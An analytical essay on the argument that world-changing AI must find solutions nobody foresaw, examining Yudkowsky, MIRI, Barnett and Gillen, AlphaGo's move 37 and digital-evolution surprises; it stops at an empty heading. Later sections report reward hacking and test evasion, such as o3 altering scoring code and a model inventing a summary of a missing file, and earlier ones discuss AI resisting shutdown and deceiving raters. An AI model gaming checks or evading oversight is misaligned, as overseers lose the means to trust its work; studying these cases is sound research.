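# Foreseeable to whom? What "unanticipated solutions" means in arguments about useful and dangerous AI

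## What is the argument that useful AI must find solutions nobody foresaw?

Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence think that nobody can, at least with present methods, build a system powerful enough to transform the world and keep it safe while it works. Part of their argument is that a system that only carries out plans people already have would change little, so a system that changes a great deal has to find solutions people did not foresee. They argue that such a system is dangerous unless someone has first solved the hard problem of directing it. A "solution" here is any plan, design, proof or sequence of actions by which a system achieves a task.

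The best-known version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of AI for two decades. In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gave a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, will kill everyone on Earth. The claim about foresight is in items 28 to 30. MIRI now publishes the list on its site with a newer preamble. Barnett and Gillen (2024), two MIRI researchers, built a longer case from the nature of scientific work in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*. MIRI's more recent statement of its position, *The Problem*, dates from February 2025, and MIRI credits Rob Bensinger as its main writer.

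### How a system finds a solution

A program searches when it generates candidate solutions, works out or tests where each one leads, scores the results and keeps the best. The programmers of the chess program Stockfish, for example, supplied the rules, a way of scoring positions and a method of looking ahead, but they generally cannot say which move it will play in a new position without running it. The number of possible sequences also grows very fast with the number of steps. Thirty options at each of ten steps give 30^10, or about 590 trillion, sequences, so nobody could learn the answer beforehand by reading through them all.

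Many modern systems acquire their skills in training. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number, the reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system so that actions which led to high reward become more likely. The algorithm looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]. This expression doesn't specify how the system should get the reward. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo Zero rewarded it for winning, and MIRI notes that it went from knowing nothing about Go to beating any human player in three days, with no access to human games. For chatbots, the reward usually comes from people's ratings of the answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

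A reward is a measurement, and a system can score well on it in a way its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Barnett and Gillen imagine an AI that learns to solve hard puzzles while a checker marks its answers. If the checker has a flaw, tampering with it earns the same reward as solving the puzzle. Attentive overseers would notice and give tampering a low score, but they still would not know what the system had learned from the correction. It might have learned something like a rule against tampering, or it might have learned a false belief that tampering fails, in which case the tampering could return once the system learned better. Yudkowsky makes a related point at a larger scale in item 18 of his list, that when humans generate the reward, a system can also get a high one by deceiving or replacing them.

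Instrumental subgoals are intermediate aims that help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. Stockfish captures pieces only because captures help it win. In the same way, MIRI argues, a capable goal-directed system will tend to treat shutdown as an obstacle, even without a survival instinct, because it is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running. Barnett and Gillen add that people also want resources and can fight back, which gives the system a strong incentive to disempower them. In a review for *Philosophy Compass*, the philosophers Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini call the general worry the Problem of Power-Seeking. As they state it, under certain assumptions, advanced AI systems are likely to seek power in dangerous ways as they pursue their goals.

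### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's argument concerns tasks called pivotal acts. The reference page on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once also used "pivotal" for enormously bad events, but by late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that settle the outcome or drastically raise the chance of a good one.

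One of the page's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed. The copies would still have to work out how to make advanced AI safe, but they could think about it for decades or centuries while little time passed outside. A tightly confined AI does not qualify if it can only report whether theorems that people chose in advance have machine-checked proofs. People could trust its output, but the page gives no obvious way to save the world with it and says MIRI would reconsider if somebody found one.

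In items 5 to 7 Yudkowsky explains why he thinks useful AI must be so powerful. He argues that other groups will build powerful AI soon after the first one does, and that some of them will be careless. A weak system, however safe, would not stop them, so the first group must use its AI to do something that stops the rest. His example is "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the processors on which people train and run AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of the power required.

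He then argues that no act is weak enough to be safe, strong enough to stop the other groups, and still out of reach without AI, which is why nobody has named one. He reasons that if people cannot solve the problem now, they must be turning to a system that can do things they could not figure out for themselves.

### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets the reasoning out in exactly the following form, which is a reconstruction of what they share.

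1. Tasks that would transform the world require solutions that people have not foreseen. (This is the usefulness premise.)
2. A system able to find solutions that people have not foreseen is dangerous by default. (This is the danger premise.)
3. Therefore a system able to do tasks that would transform the world is dangerous by default.

The words "by default" limit the conclusion. Yudkowsky thinks safe and powerful AI is possible in principle. He writes that if people got hold of a textbook from a hundred years in the future, they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. But they lack the textbook and the chance to fail many times while writing it. Barnett and Gillen likewise restrict their claim to AI that developers create with current methods. Someone can therefore accept the conclusion and still hope for a technical advance that changes the default.

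Writers mean different things by "transform the world". Yudkowsky means a pivotal act. Barnett and Gillen mean scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, with the AI either replacing human researchers or greatly speeding them up. Their benchmark is a thirtyfold speed-up, at which point the AI is doing about 97 per cent of the work. They also accept that plenty of paid work, such as writing fairly simple code, requires nothing like this and that an AI can do it safely, so the usefulness premise applies only to the most useful AI.

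Two separate arguments support the danger premise. The first is that people who do not know what a system will come up with cannot rule out harmful solutions in advance. The second is that solutions to very hard tasks tend to be dangerous, as Bensinger (2023) argues in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Suppose someone picked a plan at random, favouring shorter ones, from all the plans that would succeed in inventing whole-brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain that runs fast on a computer. Bensinger expects that carrying out this plan would, with very high probability, kill everyone. He reasons that success at something so hard usually requires knowledge and technology that can do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers resources and removes threats, and humans are both made of usable matter and potential threats. He locates the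 danger in the plan itself, whatever produced it, so the plan would be just as deadly if somebody had predicted it.

Barnett and Gillen argue for the danger premise by considering how an AI handles obstacles. An AI doing original science will run into problems that nobody listed. Working out a response to every possible problem beforehand would take a huge amount of computation, so it is more efficient for the system to work out responses as problems arise. A system that has got past a hundred different obstacles on the way to a goal can probably get past the next one of a similar kind, and that obstacle could be a safeguard. They also expect the system's goal to differ from the one its makers intended, because training on outward behaviour only loosely determines a system's goals.

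### What people cannot foresee, according to each writer

Yudkowsky makes this argument in three items. In item 28, he argues that the AI is smarter than people in whatever domain they use it, so it searches possibilities that they do not, and they can neither check all of those possibilities in their heads nor see every consequence of what the AI produces. In item 29, he argues that an output such as a design or a piece of code passes through a huge domain that people only partly understand before it has its real effects, so they cannot inspect the output and determine whether its consequences will be good. This difficulty would remain even if they had a complete list of the AI's options.

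In item 30, Yudkowsky turns to pivotal acts, and his claim changes twice. He first says that any pivotal act people cannot perform today will depend on the AI having figured out things about the world that they do not know, which lets it make plans they could not. At the very least, it will know that a certain sequence of actions leads to the outcome they want. He then says that people, lacking the AI's knowledge, will not be competent to work out all the results of that sequence. Finally, he says that no pivotal output exists that humans could check and then, only after checking, use safely to save the world.

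He supports this by comparing AI with people. Nobody could guarantee that they understood every effect of a plan written by an unaligned human who was as smart as they were and trying to fool them. If they can guarantee this for an AI's plans, then the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

Making a plan, tracing all the effects of someone else's plan and judging whether it is safe to use are three different abilities, but the argument in item 30 goes from a claim about one to a claim about the next within a few sentences. A student who could never have found a proof may be able to follow it line by line, though how far this carries over to the plans of a powerful AI is a separate question.

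Barnett and Gillen claim less about human limits. Their "hard tasks" have very large search spaces, demand a wide range of skills, and require the AI to do things outside its initial training. They are also "outcome-oriented", which means that people can describe success but not the steps. Somebody can write down what a cure for cancer must do (remove every cancer cell, leave the other cells intact, and leave the patient otherwise unharmed) without knowing the steps that would achieve it. The obstacles along the way are also unpredictable. Barnett and Gillen do not mean that humans could never achieve the task with substantial effort. People just don't know the procedure when they set the AI to work.

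Their formal definition of an outcome goal makes the same idea exact. Let *a* be the system's early actions, *s* a later state of the world, and *g* the goal. The goal is about outcomes if MI(*a*; *g* | *s*) ≤ ε, where MI is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another, and ε is a small number. Once you know the later state, learning which early actions led to it tells you almost nothing more about whether the goal was met. Any route to the right end state counts equally, including routes the person who set the goal never considered.

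Barnett and Gillen also argue that people cannot simply supply the missing foresight as the work proceeds. A human who directed what the AI learned at every stage would need to understand both the problem and the gaps in the AI's skills. Research would then move at little more than human speed, and the thirtyfold gain would disappear. Yet much of their worry about control comes from research that people cannot follow. They ask developers, among other things, to stop using an AI whose work humans do not understand, and they say control is less of a problem where humans understand all of the work.

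MIRI attributes the gap in foresight to the AI's greater ability. *The Problem* is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. It argues that almost any goal is unsafe to give such a system because developers "can't predict in advance what strategies the ASI will think of". It also argues that training on human ratings breaks down once people are not smart enough to fully understand the solutions they are rating, including the long-term consequences of very sophisticated plans and inventions. According to MIRI, the specifics of a superintelligence's behaviour seem impossible to predict today, but its general direction, towards more resources and more control, seems predictable. Whether people can foresee a solution therefore also depends on how specific the prediction must be, since a person may predict the type of a solution and miss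 the exact one.

### Four meanings of "foreseen"

These claims concern different people in different positions. Sorted by who does the foreseeing, and when, "foreseen" can mean four things:

- In the designer sense, the people who built or set up the system expected the solution.
- In the expert sense, competent people in the field could have predicted it with stated time and tools.
- In the any-human sense, some human could in principle have thought of it.
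- In the recognition sense, people can tell that it works, or that it is harmful, once someone shows it to them.

MIRI uses the designer sense when it mentions strategies that developers cannot predict, and the recognition sense when it mentions solutions that raters cannot understand. Barnett and Gillen's missing procedure fits the designer sense and perhaps the expert sense. They say explicitly that they are not claiming a cure for cancer is beyond any human. Yudkowsky's item 30 starts close to the any-human sense and ends with the recognition sense.

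The three-step argument is valid only if "foreseen" has the same meaning in both premises. If an AI designs a new drug and its makers had no idea which molecule it would choose, the solution was unforeseen in the designer sense, and in that sense the usefulness premise looks easy to grant. But if the danger premise rests on the claim that people could not spot a harmful design even with the design in front of them, it uses the recognition sense. The two premises together then imply nothing about the drug-designing AI, because chemists might be able to test a molecule they would never have thought of. The argument would also need to show that people cannot evaluate solutions the AI's makers did not expect.

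## What does it mean to foresee a solution?

A claim that nobody could have foreseen a solution is incomplete until the person making it has decided who does the foreseeing, what they foresee, when they do it, how much time and which tools they have, and how probable they must have thought the solution was. People who disagree about whether a solution was foreseeable may have decided these things differently.

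A famous move in the board game Go makes a good test case. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of it than the other. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the chance of anyone playing the program's move 37 in the second game was 1 in 10,000, and the move upended centuries of traditional wisdom.

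### Five things to settle

Even among experts, whether a move was foreseeable depends on the person. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional who commentated on the match in English, told the American Go E-Journal after the second game that he had expected AlphaGo's move 102 in the first game. He said the move had clearly surprised Lee, perhaps because Lee underestimated the program. Lee was widely considered the greatest player of the decade. Anyone who claims that experts foresaw a move therefore has to say whether they mean one expert, most experts or the best one.

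People can foresee the exact solution to a problem, its general type, whether it will succeed, or its side effects. Before the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, experts forecast who would win. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, gave the two sides equal chances. That forecast didn't cover particular moves.

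An exact solution is never more probable than a type that includes it. If a type T contains the alternatives s₁, s₂ and so on, only one of which can happen, then P(T) = P(s₁) + P(s₂) + …, which is at least as large as any single term. When AlphaGo chose move 37, at least 325 points were empty. Suppose 300 of them each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played next. The chance that the next move would be one of those 300 would then be 3 per cent, so unlikely moves as a type would turn up fairly often even though each one was very rare.

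Whether a solution is foreseeable can depend on the date and the tools available. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) uses KataGo, a later Go program, to analyze the game. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same move that astonished professionals in 2016. Someone using KataGo in 2019 could have come close to predicting it.

The required probability matters because a long list can easily include the right answer. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI safety, gives the example of a chess position with 20 legal moves. Someone who assigns each move a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, meaning that things they call 5 per cent likely happen 5 per cent of the time. They have listed the move that is played, but they have not foreseen it in any useful sense. A harmful side effect may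 count as foreseen at a much lower probability, since people often prepare for accidents they think unlikely.

The four senses of "foreseen" are different settings of these choices.

| Sense | Who | When | Time and tools | How probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | The people who built or set up the system | Before the system produces the solution | Whatever they actually used | They expected it |
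| Expert | Competent people in the field | Before anyone shows them the solution | A stated amount | Above a stated threshold |
| Any-human | Any person at all | Before anyone shows them the solution | Whatever is possible in principle | No threshold, since it is enough that someone could have the idea |
| Recognition | Whoever has to judge the solution | After they see it | A stated amount | Enough to trust the verdict that it works, or is harmful |

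In the first three senses, people may foresee any of the four objects, so "the designers foresaw it" is unclear until we know which object "it" refers to. The designer sense also requires different evidence from the expert and any-human senses, because it concerns what people did expect, which their notes or messages might show. The other two concern what people could have predicted or thought of, and if nobody on record predicted a solution, that may only mean that nobody tried.

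### Predicting the win without the moves

In 2008 Yudkowsky, who plays chess about twice a year, described what he could foresee in a game against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He could guess that Kasparov would avoid a few plainly bad moves, but he could say little else about the next move. He could still predict that Kasparov would win. He compared this to riding in a friend's car through a strange city on the way to the airport. The passenger does not know which way the friend will turn at each junction but is confident of arriving.

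Both predictions depend on knowing what someone is trying to do and how good they are at it. Without that knowledge, the result can be as hard to foresee as the steps. In early 2016, Go experts knew AlphaGo would try to win, but they had seen few of its games and did not know how strong it had become.

We can also be confident that a system will succeed without knowing much about the side effects. A passenger may be sure that a friend will get them to the airport but have no idea whether the friend will speed on the way. This hardly matters in chess, where a win counts the same however Kasparov gets it, but it matters a great deal when an AI is supposed to cure a disease.

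Yudkowsky's confidence that he would lose to Kasparov comes from what he knows about Kasparov, not from his guesses about the moves. He showed this by imagining a computer that plays at random according to those guesses. If he thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Kasparov will make a certain move, the computer makes it 10 per cent of the time. At every turn his forecast for the computer is identical to his forecast for Kasparov, but he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He can forecast the same moves for both opponents and still expect different results because nobody can trace all the sequences of moves that follow from a position.

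A move that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely is therefore probably a blunder if the random player makes it, but if Kasparov makes it, he has probably seen something Yudkowsky missed. Arbital makes the same comparison with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. As people come to think a program is more capable, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome, a state of mind Arbital calls "Vingean uncertainty".

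The name comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers run into trouble with any character cleverer than themselves.

Suppose a weaker chess player could name, in every position, the move a stronger player would make. She could then play those moves herself and do exactly as well as the stronger player, so she would not be weaker. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalises the point. Less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, provided the domain is too complicated for perfect play and the predictor has no machine to help.

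The condition about machines is important. A reader objected on the same page that anybody could, in principle, work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper and so predict every move. This is true, but if a program examines a hundred million positions a second, a person examining one a second would need about three years to reproduce one second of its work. The argument is about what people can predict with ordinary human time and tools, so it does not show that a person could never work out a move.

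### What Yampolskiy's proof rules out

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) offers a proof by contradiction that superintelligent systems are unpredictable. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

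The argument works only if "the decisions" means all of them. A person who can predict one decision, or nine in ten, cannot match the system's whole performance, and no contradiction follows. If P(h, d) means that person h predicts decision d, the proof gives

∀h ∃d ¬P(h, d),

or in words, for every person there is at least one decision that this person fails to predict. To show that some particular solution is beyond everyone, one would need

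∃d ∀h ¬P(h, d),

which says that there is a decision that no person predicts. The first statement does not imply the second. Suppose the system makes only two decisions, and Ann predicts one while Ben predicts the other. Neither of them can match the system, but somebody foresaw each decision. Still less does the proof show that people cannot foresee any of a system's solutions.

Yampolskiy's proof concerns the exact actions of a superintelligence. He says it still allows better-than-random statistical prediction, and he quotes writers who think people can predict a good deal about superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected one to start colonising space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics let people exclude some futures. These forecasts are about types of outcome.

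Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem from computer science, under which no single method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Here too the limit applies to a method that must work in every case, so people can still prove things about particular programs.

Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer, but that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. I am more cautious about the second claim, because it also assumes that nobody can establish that a system is safe without predicting its exact actions. A chess beginner playing a strong program over the internet cannot predict its moves, but can still be sure that it will not knock over the board.

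### Surprise from a less able system

The same example appears in a copy of Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which concerns all the options open to a system. A system is cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot effectively imagine or search everything it might do there. For the beginner, the chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the wider world.

Uncontainability differs from unpredictability. A beginner can list White's 20 legal first moves in chess and still not know which one a strong program will choose. But the beginner cannot list the program's possible plans for the next thirty moves.

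Greater intelligence is the classic reason a system might be uncontainable. It makes no difference in noughts and crosses, because a person who knows the basic strategies can already play perfectly. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* therefore says to expect surprising solutions only in "rich" problems, where more computing power keeps finding better solutions. In a strong form of uncontainability, people would not recognise the solution as one even if they saw it in advance, just as someone in the eleventh century would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner.

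But a system can also surprise people while being less competent than they are overall, because it may search possibilities that humans find hard to handle. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be viewed this way. Such anecdotes are often used as evidence that an AI could outwit people who try to stop it, but I think they are poor evidence of that if the program found its solution by trying things no person would bother to try. The strange solution could still do damage, so this doesn't refute the danger premise, but supporting that premise takes evidence about the system's abilities as well as evidence of surprise.

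### Which senses imply which

In these comparisons, foreseeing a solution means foreseeing that exact solution. If the designers expected it, or experts could have predicted it, then some human could have thought of it, because designers and experts are human. The only exception is when a tool supplies the idea, as when an analyst predicts the next move in a Go game by reading it off KataGo's screen.

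A solution can be foreseeable in the any-human sense even if a forecaster would have been unlikely to predict it. In the fourth game of the match, Lee played a move 78 that helped him win, and Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance as AlphaGo's move 37. Lee is human, so the move was foreseeable in the any-human sense, but at those odds a forecaster would hardly ever have been right to bet on it.

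Designers and experts can each foresee what the other misses. A team that has watched earlier versions of its program exploit a particular bug will expect the program to do so again, while outside experts who have never seen it run may not. Redmond expected AlphaGo's move 102 in the first game, but an engineer who barely plays Go could have worked on the program for years without forming an opinion about that move.

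People can recognise solutions they could not have predicted. The number 10,403 is the product of two primes. The simplest way to find them is to try dividing by each prime in turn, which takes 25 failed attempts before reaching 101 and finding that 101 × 103 works. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. If the two primes have 300 digits each, a laptop can still check them almost instantly, but no publicly known method can find them in a reasonable time on ordinary computers.

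If "in principle" allows unlimited time, then being able to recognize a solution does imply that a human could have thought of it. Suppose people can write the solution in a finite number of symbols and can reliably check any candidate. Someone could then try every possible string, shortest first, until they found the right one. For a 300-digit factor, this might take something like 10^300 checks. The any-human sense can therefore exclude such solutions only if it sets some limit on time.

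Someone can also predict a solution without being able to tell whether it works. Redmond expected move 102 because he thought White had to do something like it, but he added that a player needs "the reading", the calculation of what follows, to back it up. Mathematicians can likewise think of a conjecture long before anyone can tell whether it is true.

The prime factors example is the important one for the argument about pivotal acts. It shows that Yudkowsky's inference from whether people can make a plan to whether they can trace its effects is not valid in general. It doesn't show that the inference fails for pivotal acts, because multiplying is enough to check everything one might want to know about a factor, and no such test exists for a plan to change the world.

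### Grading move 37

The figure of 1 in 10,000 needs some care before anyone uses it to grade how foreseeable move 37 was, because it is a program's estimate of human behaviour. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo in 2015, says in an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture that the program calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of a player selecting the move. Google's *AlphaGo* explains that the developers trained the program's neural networks on 30 million moves by human experts, until the networks could predict the human move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent.

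AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human player would choose the move was very low. Someone picking blindly from the roughly 325 empty points would have chosen it about thirty times as often. Redmond, who admitted that he did not really understand the mechanics, thought the move was at the edge of AlphaGo's search and that the program promoted it after analysing the variations that followed. A 57 per cent success rate on typical moves doesn't show that the program's very small probabilities are accurate. The estimate also covers only what players would choose in a normal game, not what they could find if someone gave them a week and told them to look for something odd.

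AlphaGo's designers did not foresee the exact move. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that one of the programmers "dug into the files" to find how likely it had been. Knowing the design would not have been enough to predict it. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that two copies of AlphaGo trained separately need not both play the move, because training involves chance. But the designers did foresee the general type of move. They wanted to beat the best players rather than mimic them, and had the program play thousands of games against itself to discover new strategies, and so planned for it to play some unfamiliar moves.

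Experts did not foresee it either, at least not with the time and tools they had. Redmond said the move "really took me by surprise" and that he was pretty sure it surprised Lee too. Reports of the first reactions vary in strength. In his match log, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive Hassabis (2016) wrote only that AlphaGo made creative moves that surprised the expert commentators. According to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, whose writer was watching the game, Redmond took the move for a transmission error. Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) wrote that professional commentators initially thought it was a mistake. These reactions don't show what a panel of professionals would have predicted if given a day to study the position. With KataGo available, the move would probably count as foreseeable.

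I would call the move foreseeable in the any-human sense, though the evidence is indirect. It was trivially foreseeable because any beginner can point to an empty spot on the board. The harder question is whether a person could have chosen it for good reasons. Fan Hui thinks no experienced human player would ever have played it, but he was describing how players behave after centuries of conventional teaching, not what they are able to conceive. Players already had a name for this type of move, a shoulder hit, and two games later Lee found a move that was supposedly just as unlikely.

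People soon recognized the move's strength. The day after the game, the Go writer Kierulf's *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016) described how the "creative shoulder hit" made AlphaGo's earlier, unorthodox moves work. Lee said that he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities, but that the move changed his mind. The commentators who suspected an error had first viewed the move as Yudkowsky would view one by his random player, and later came to see it as he would see one of Kasparov's.

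This evidence has a weakness, because by the next day everyone knew that AlphaGo had won, and it is much easier to see the point of a move after a victory. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead during the game, while Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of winning from the midway point. Hassabis later said that the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place about a hundred moves after AlphaGo played it. Finding out whether experts could recognise move 37 as a good move, rather than as part of a win, would have required asking them before they knew the result.

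## What did the system's designers expect?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. If a machine can do only what its makers order, they should be able to foresee everything it does, so none of its solutions would be unforeseen in the designer sense.

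A century later, Alan Turing took up her claim in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", mostly because he predicted their behavior from hurried calculations. He would assume that one voltage was probably the same as another, then forget the assumption before the experiment was over. He argued that people who believe machines cannot surprise anyone suppose that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. A programmer can know every instruction in a program and still expect the wrong result.

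Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, points out that Lovelace never mentioned surprise, so Turing had changed the subject slightly. A rainbow can surprise people without any ambition to originate anything, and a friend can come up with an original theorem without surprising those who know her. Delacroix thinks Lovelace is still right about machines and originality. But Turing's version matters more for safety, because a designer choosing safeguards needs to know what the system will do, regardless of who deserves the credit.

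Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed the Lovelace Test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. Roughly, a system passes if its human architect cannot account for how it produced its output. In a conversation in Mind Matters (2020), Bringsjord said that the right sort of novel would get his attention, provided he could first verify that nobody had stored any of it in the machine.

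The Lovelace test depends on whether designers can explain a result afterwards, while Turing was talking about whether they expected it. If a result surprises a program's designers and they then trace its cause, it was a surprise in Turing's sense, but the program fails the Lovelace test. The reverse is now common. The people who train a chatbot expect it to know the capital of France, but they generally cannot trace how the billions of numbers inside it produce the answer. On a strict reading, the chatbot passes the Lovelace test with an answer they expected. The designer sense of "foreseen" is about expectation, so it follows Turing.

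### Surprises from digital evolution

Some of the best-documented surprises come from digital evolution, in which a program copies candidate designs, changes the copies at random and keeps breeding from the best. In engineering work, a formula called a fitness function usually decides which are best. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for stories of results they had not expected and chose 32 of the 90 submissions. They define surprise as seeing an outcome that differs significantly from what one expected. Because the collection is a "greatest hits" selection, it is weak evidence of how often designers are surprised, and they suggest a survey to find out.

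In 1994 Karl Sims bred simulated creatures made of blocks and hoped they would learn to walk. He scored each one on its average speed during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and then fell over, which gave them a high speed without any walking. Some added a somersault to go further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

An outside expert who read the scoring rule carefully might have seen this coming, since it takes only school physics to know that a falling tower moves fast. But Krcah, who built on Sims's work, knew about one such trick and still did not foresee another when he tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored the height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers that stood still. He then scored how far the block that started nearest the ground rose above it. To his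 surprise, some creatures now scored almost ten times better. They were long poles with heavy blocks on top, which kicked off and fell head first so that the foot swung up into the air.

Charles Ofria's case is closer to the worries about powerful AI, because his organisms got past a test. He was studying digital organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that he was giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. They had evolved to respond to those inputs by not copying, so they passed the test and copied quickly outside it.

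Ofria then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. Organisms evolved that randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fraction of them passed each test. A software tester could probably have warned him about the fixed inputs, but would have been less likely to predict the randomness.

A program that learned to play the Atari game Q\*bert found two ways to exploit bugs in it, one more foreseeable than the other. In the first, it scored points repeatedly by jumping off the edge of the board and baiting an enemy to jump with it, because the game failed to count this as a lost life. People already knew about this bug, so a well-informed outsider could have predicted the trick even if the researchers did not. The program also found a sequence of moves that made the board blink and the points pile up, which raised the record from around 24,000 to nearly a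 million. Even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know about this second bug, although people had been playing the game for decades.

Experts can also fail to predict a solution that they reject as soon as they see it. Marc Schoenauer's team used digital evolution to work out the layers of rock underground from the echoes of explosions, scoring the results with a standard criterion from geology. The results scored very well, but an expert who looked at the layouts said that nobody with any experience of seismic data could mistake them for a solution. The experts had never thought to rule out such absurd layouts.

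Judgements about what an outsider would have foreseen need some caution. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency, after learning what happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. Sims's falling towers seem obvious to anyone who has just read the explanation. Without a record of what outsiders said beforehand, the claim that an expert could have predicted the result is only a guess.

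### Unwanted solutions and unexpected ones

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind, 2020) describes a list of about 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. The designers had forgotten to specify that the block should stay upright.

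Krakovna and colleagues place such failures on a spectrum with AlphaGo's move 37 at the other end. People expected neither kind of solution, but the designers were happy with move 37. They add that there is no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. A designer therefore can't tell from surprise alone whether a solution is good or bad.

A designer can also expect a solution without wanting it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that each contain a loophole. In one, a model has to complete a set of written tasks, but the file for one task is empty, and the model learns that the checker looks only for an answer in the right format. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that did not exist. The researchers had left the file empty to see whether a model would do this.

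Their definition of gaming requires that an action score highly and that the developers or users did not intend it, but not that it surprised them. All the leading models they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models, each before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 per cent. These are good measurements of how readily models take a loophole, but they do not measure how many loopholes designers fail to notice. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had already separated wanted from scored behaviour by giving each of its small test worlds a second score, hidden from the agent, for what the designers wanted. Such a score would catch an unwanted solution whether or not anyone had predicted it.

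### Reward hacking in 2025

METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of advanced AI models, prepared for cheating. It tried its tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make the tasks harder to cheat on. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) nevertheless reports that OpenAI's model o3 altered scoring code or found the answers the scorer used in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On one task in RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench partly because it could see the whole scoring function there.

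METR therefore foresaw the type of behaviour, at least well enough to guard against it, but missed particular instances. Testing the tasks on people may have given false reassurance. METR knows of only one case of a paid human tester doing the same sort of thing, although testers earned more for better scores. It adds that people have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

The older cases were easy to explain because the systems had no idea what their designers intended, but o3 seems to have known. After o3 had planned one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On another task, adding instructions to solve the problem in the intended way or not to cheat made almost no difference. Designers could reasonably have expected a model that understands their wishes to follow them, or at least to follow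 an explicit instruction, but on this task they would have been wrong.

Developers have reported similar behaviour in their own models. According to Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 sometimes wrote code that handled only the tests it was given, and traced this at least partly to training that had rewarded such code.

### The Hugging Face incident

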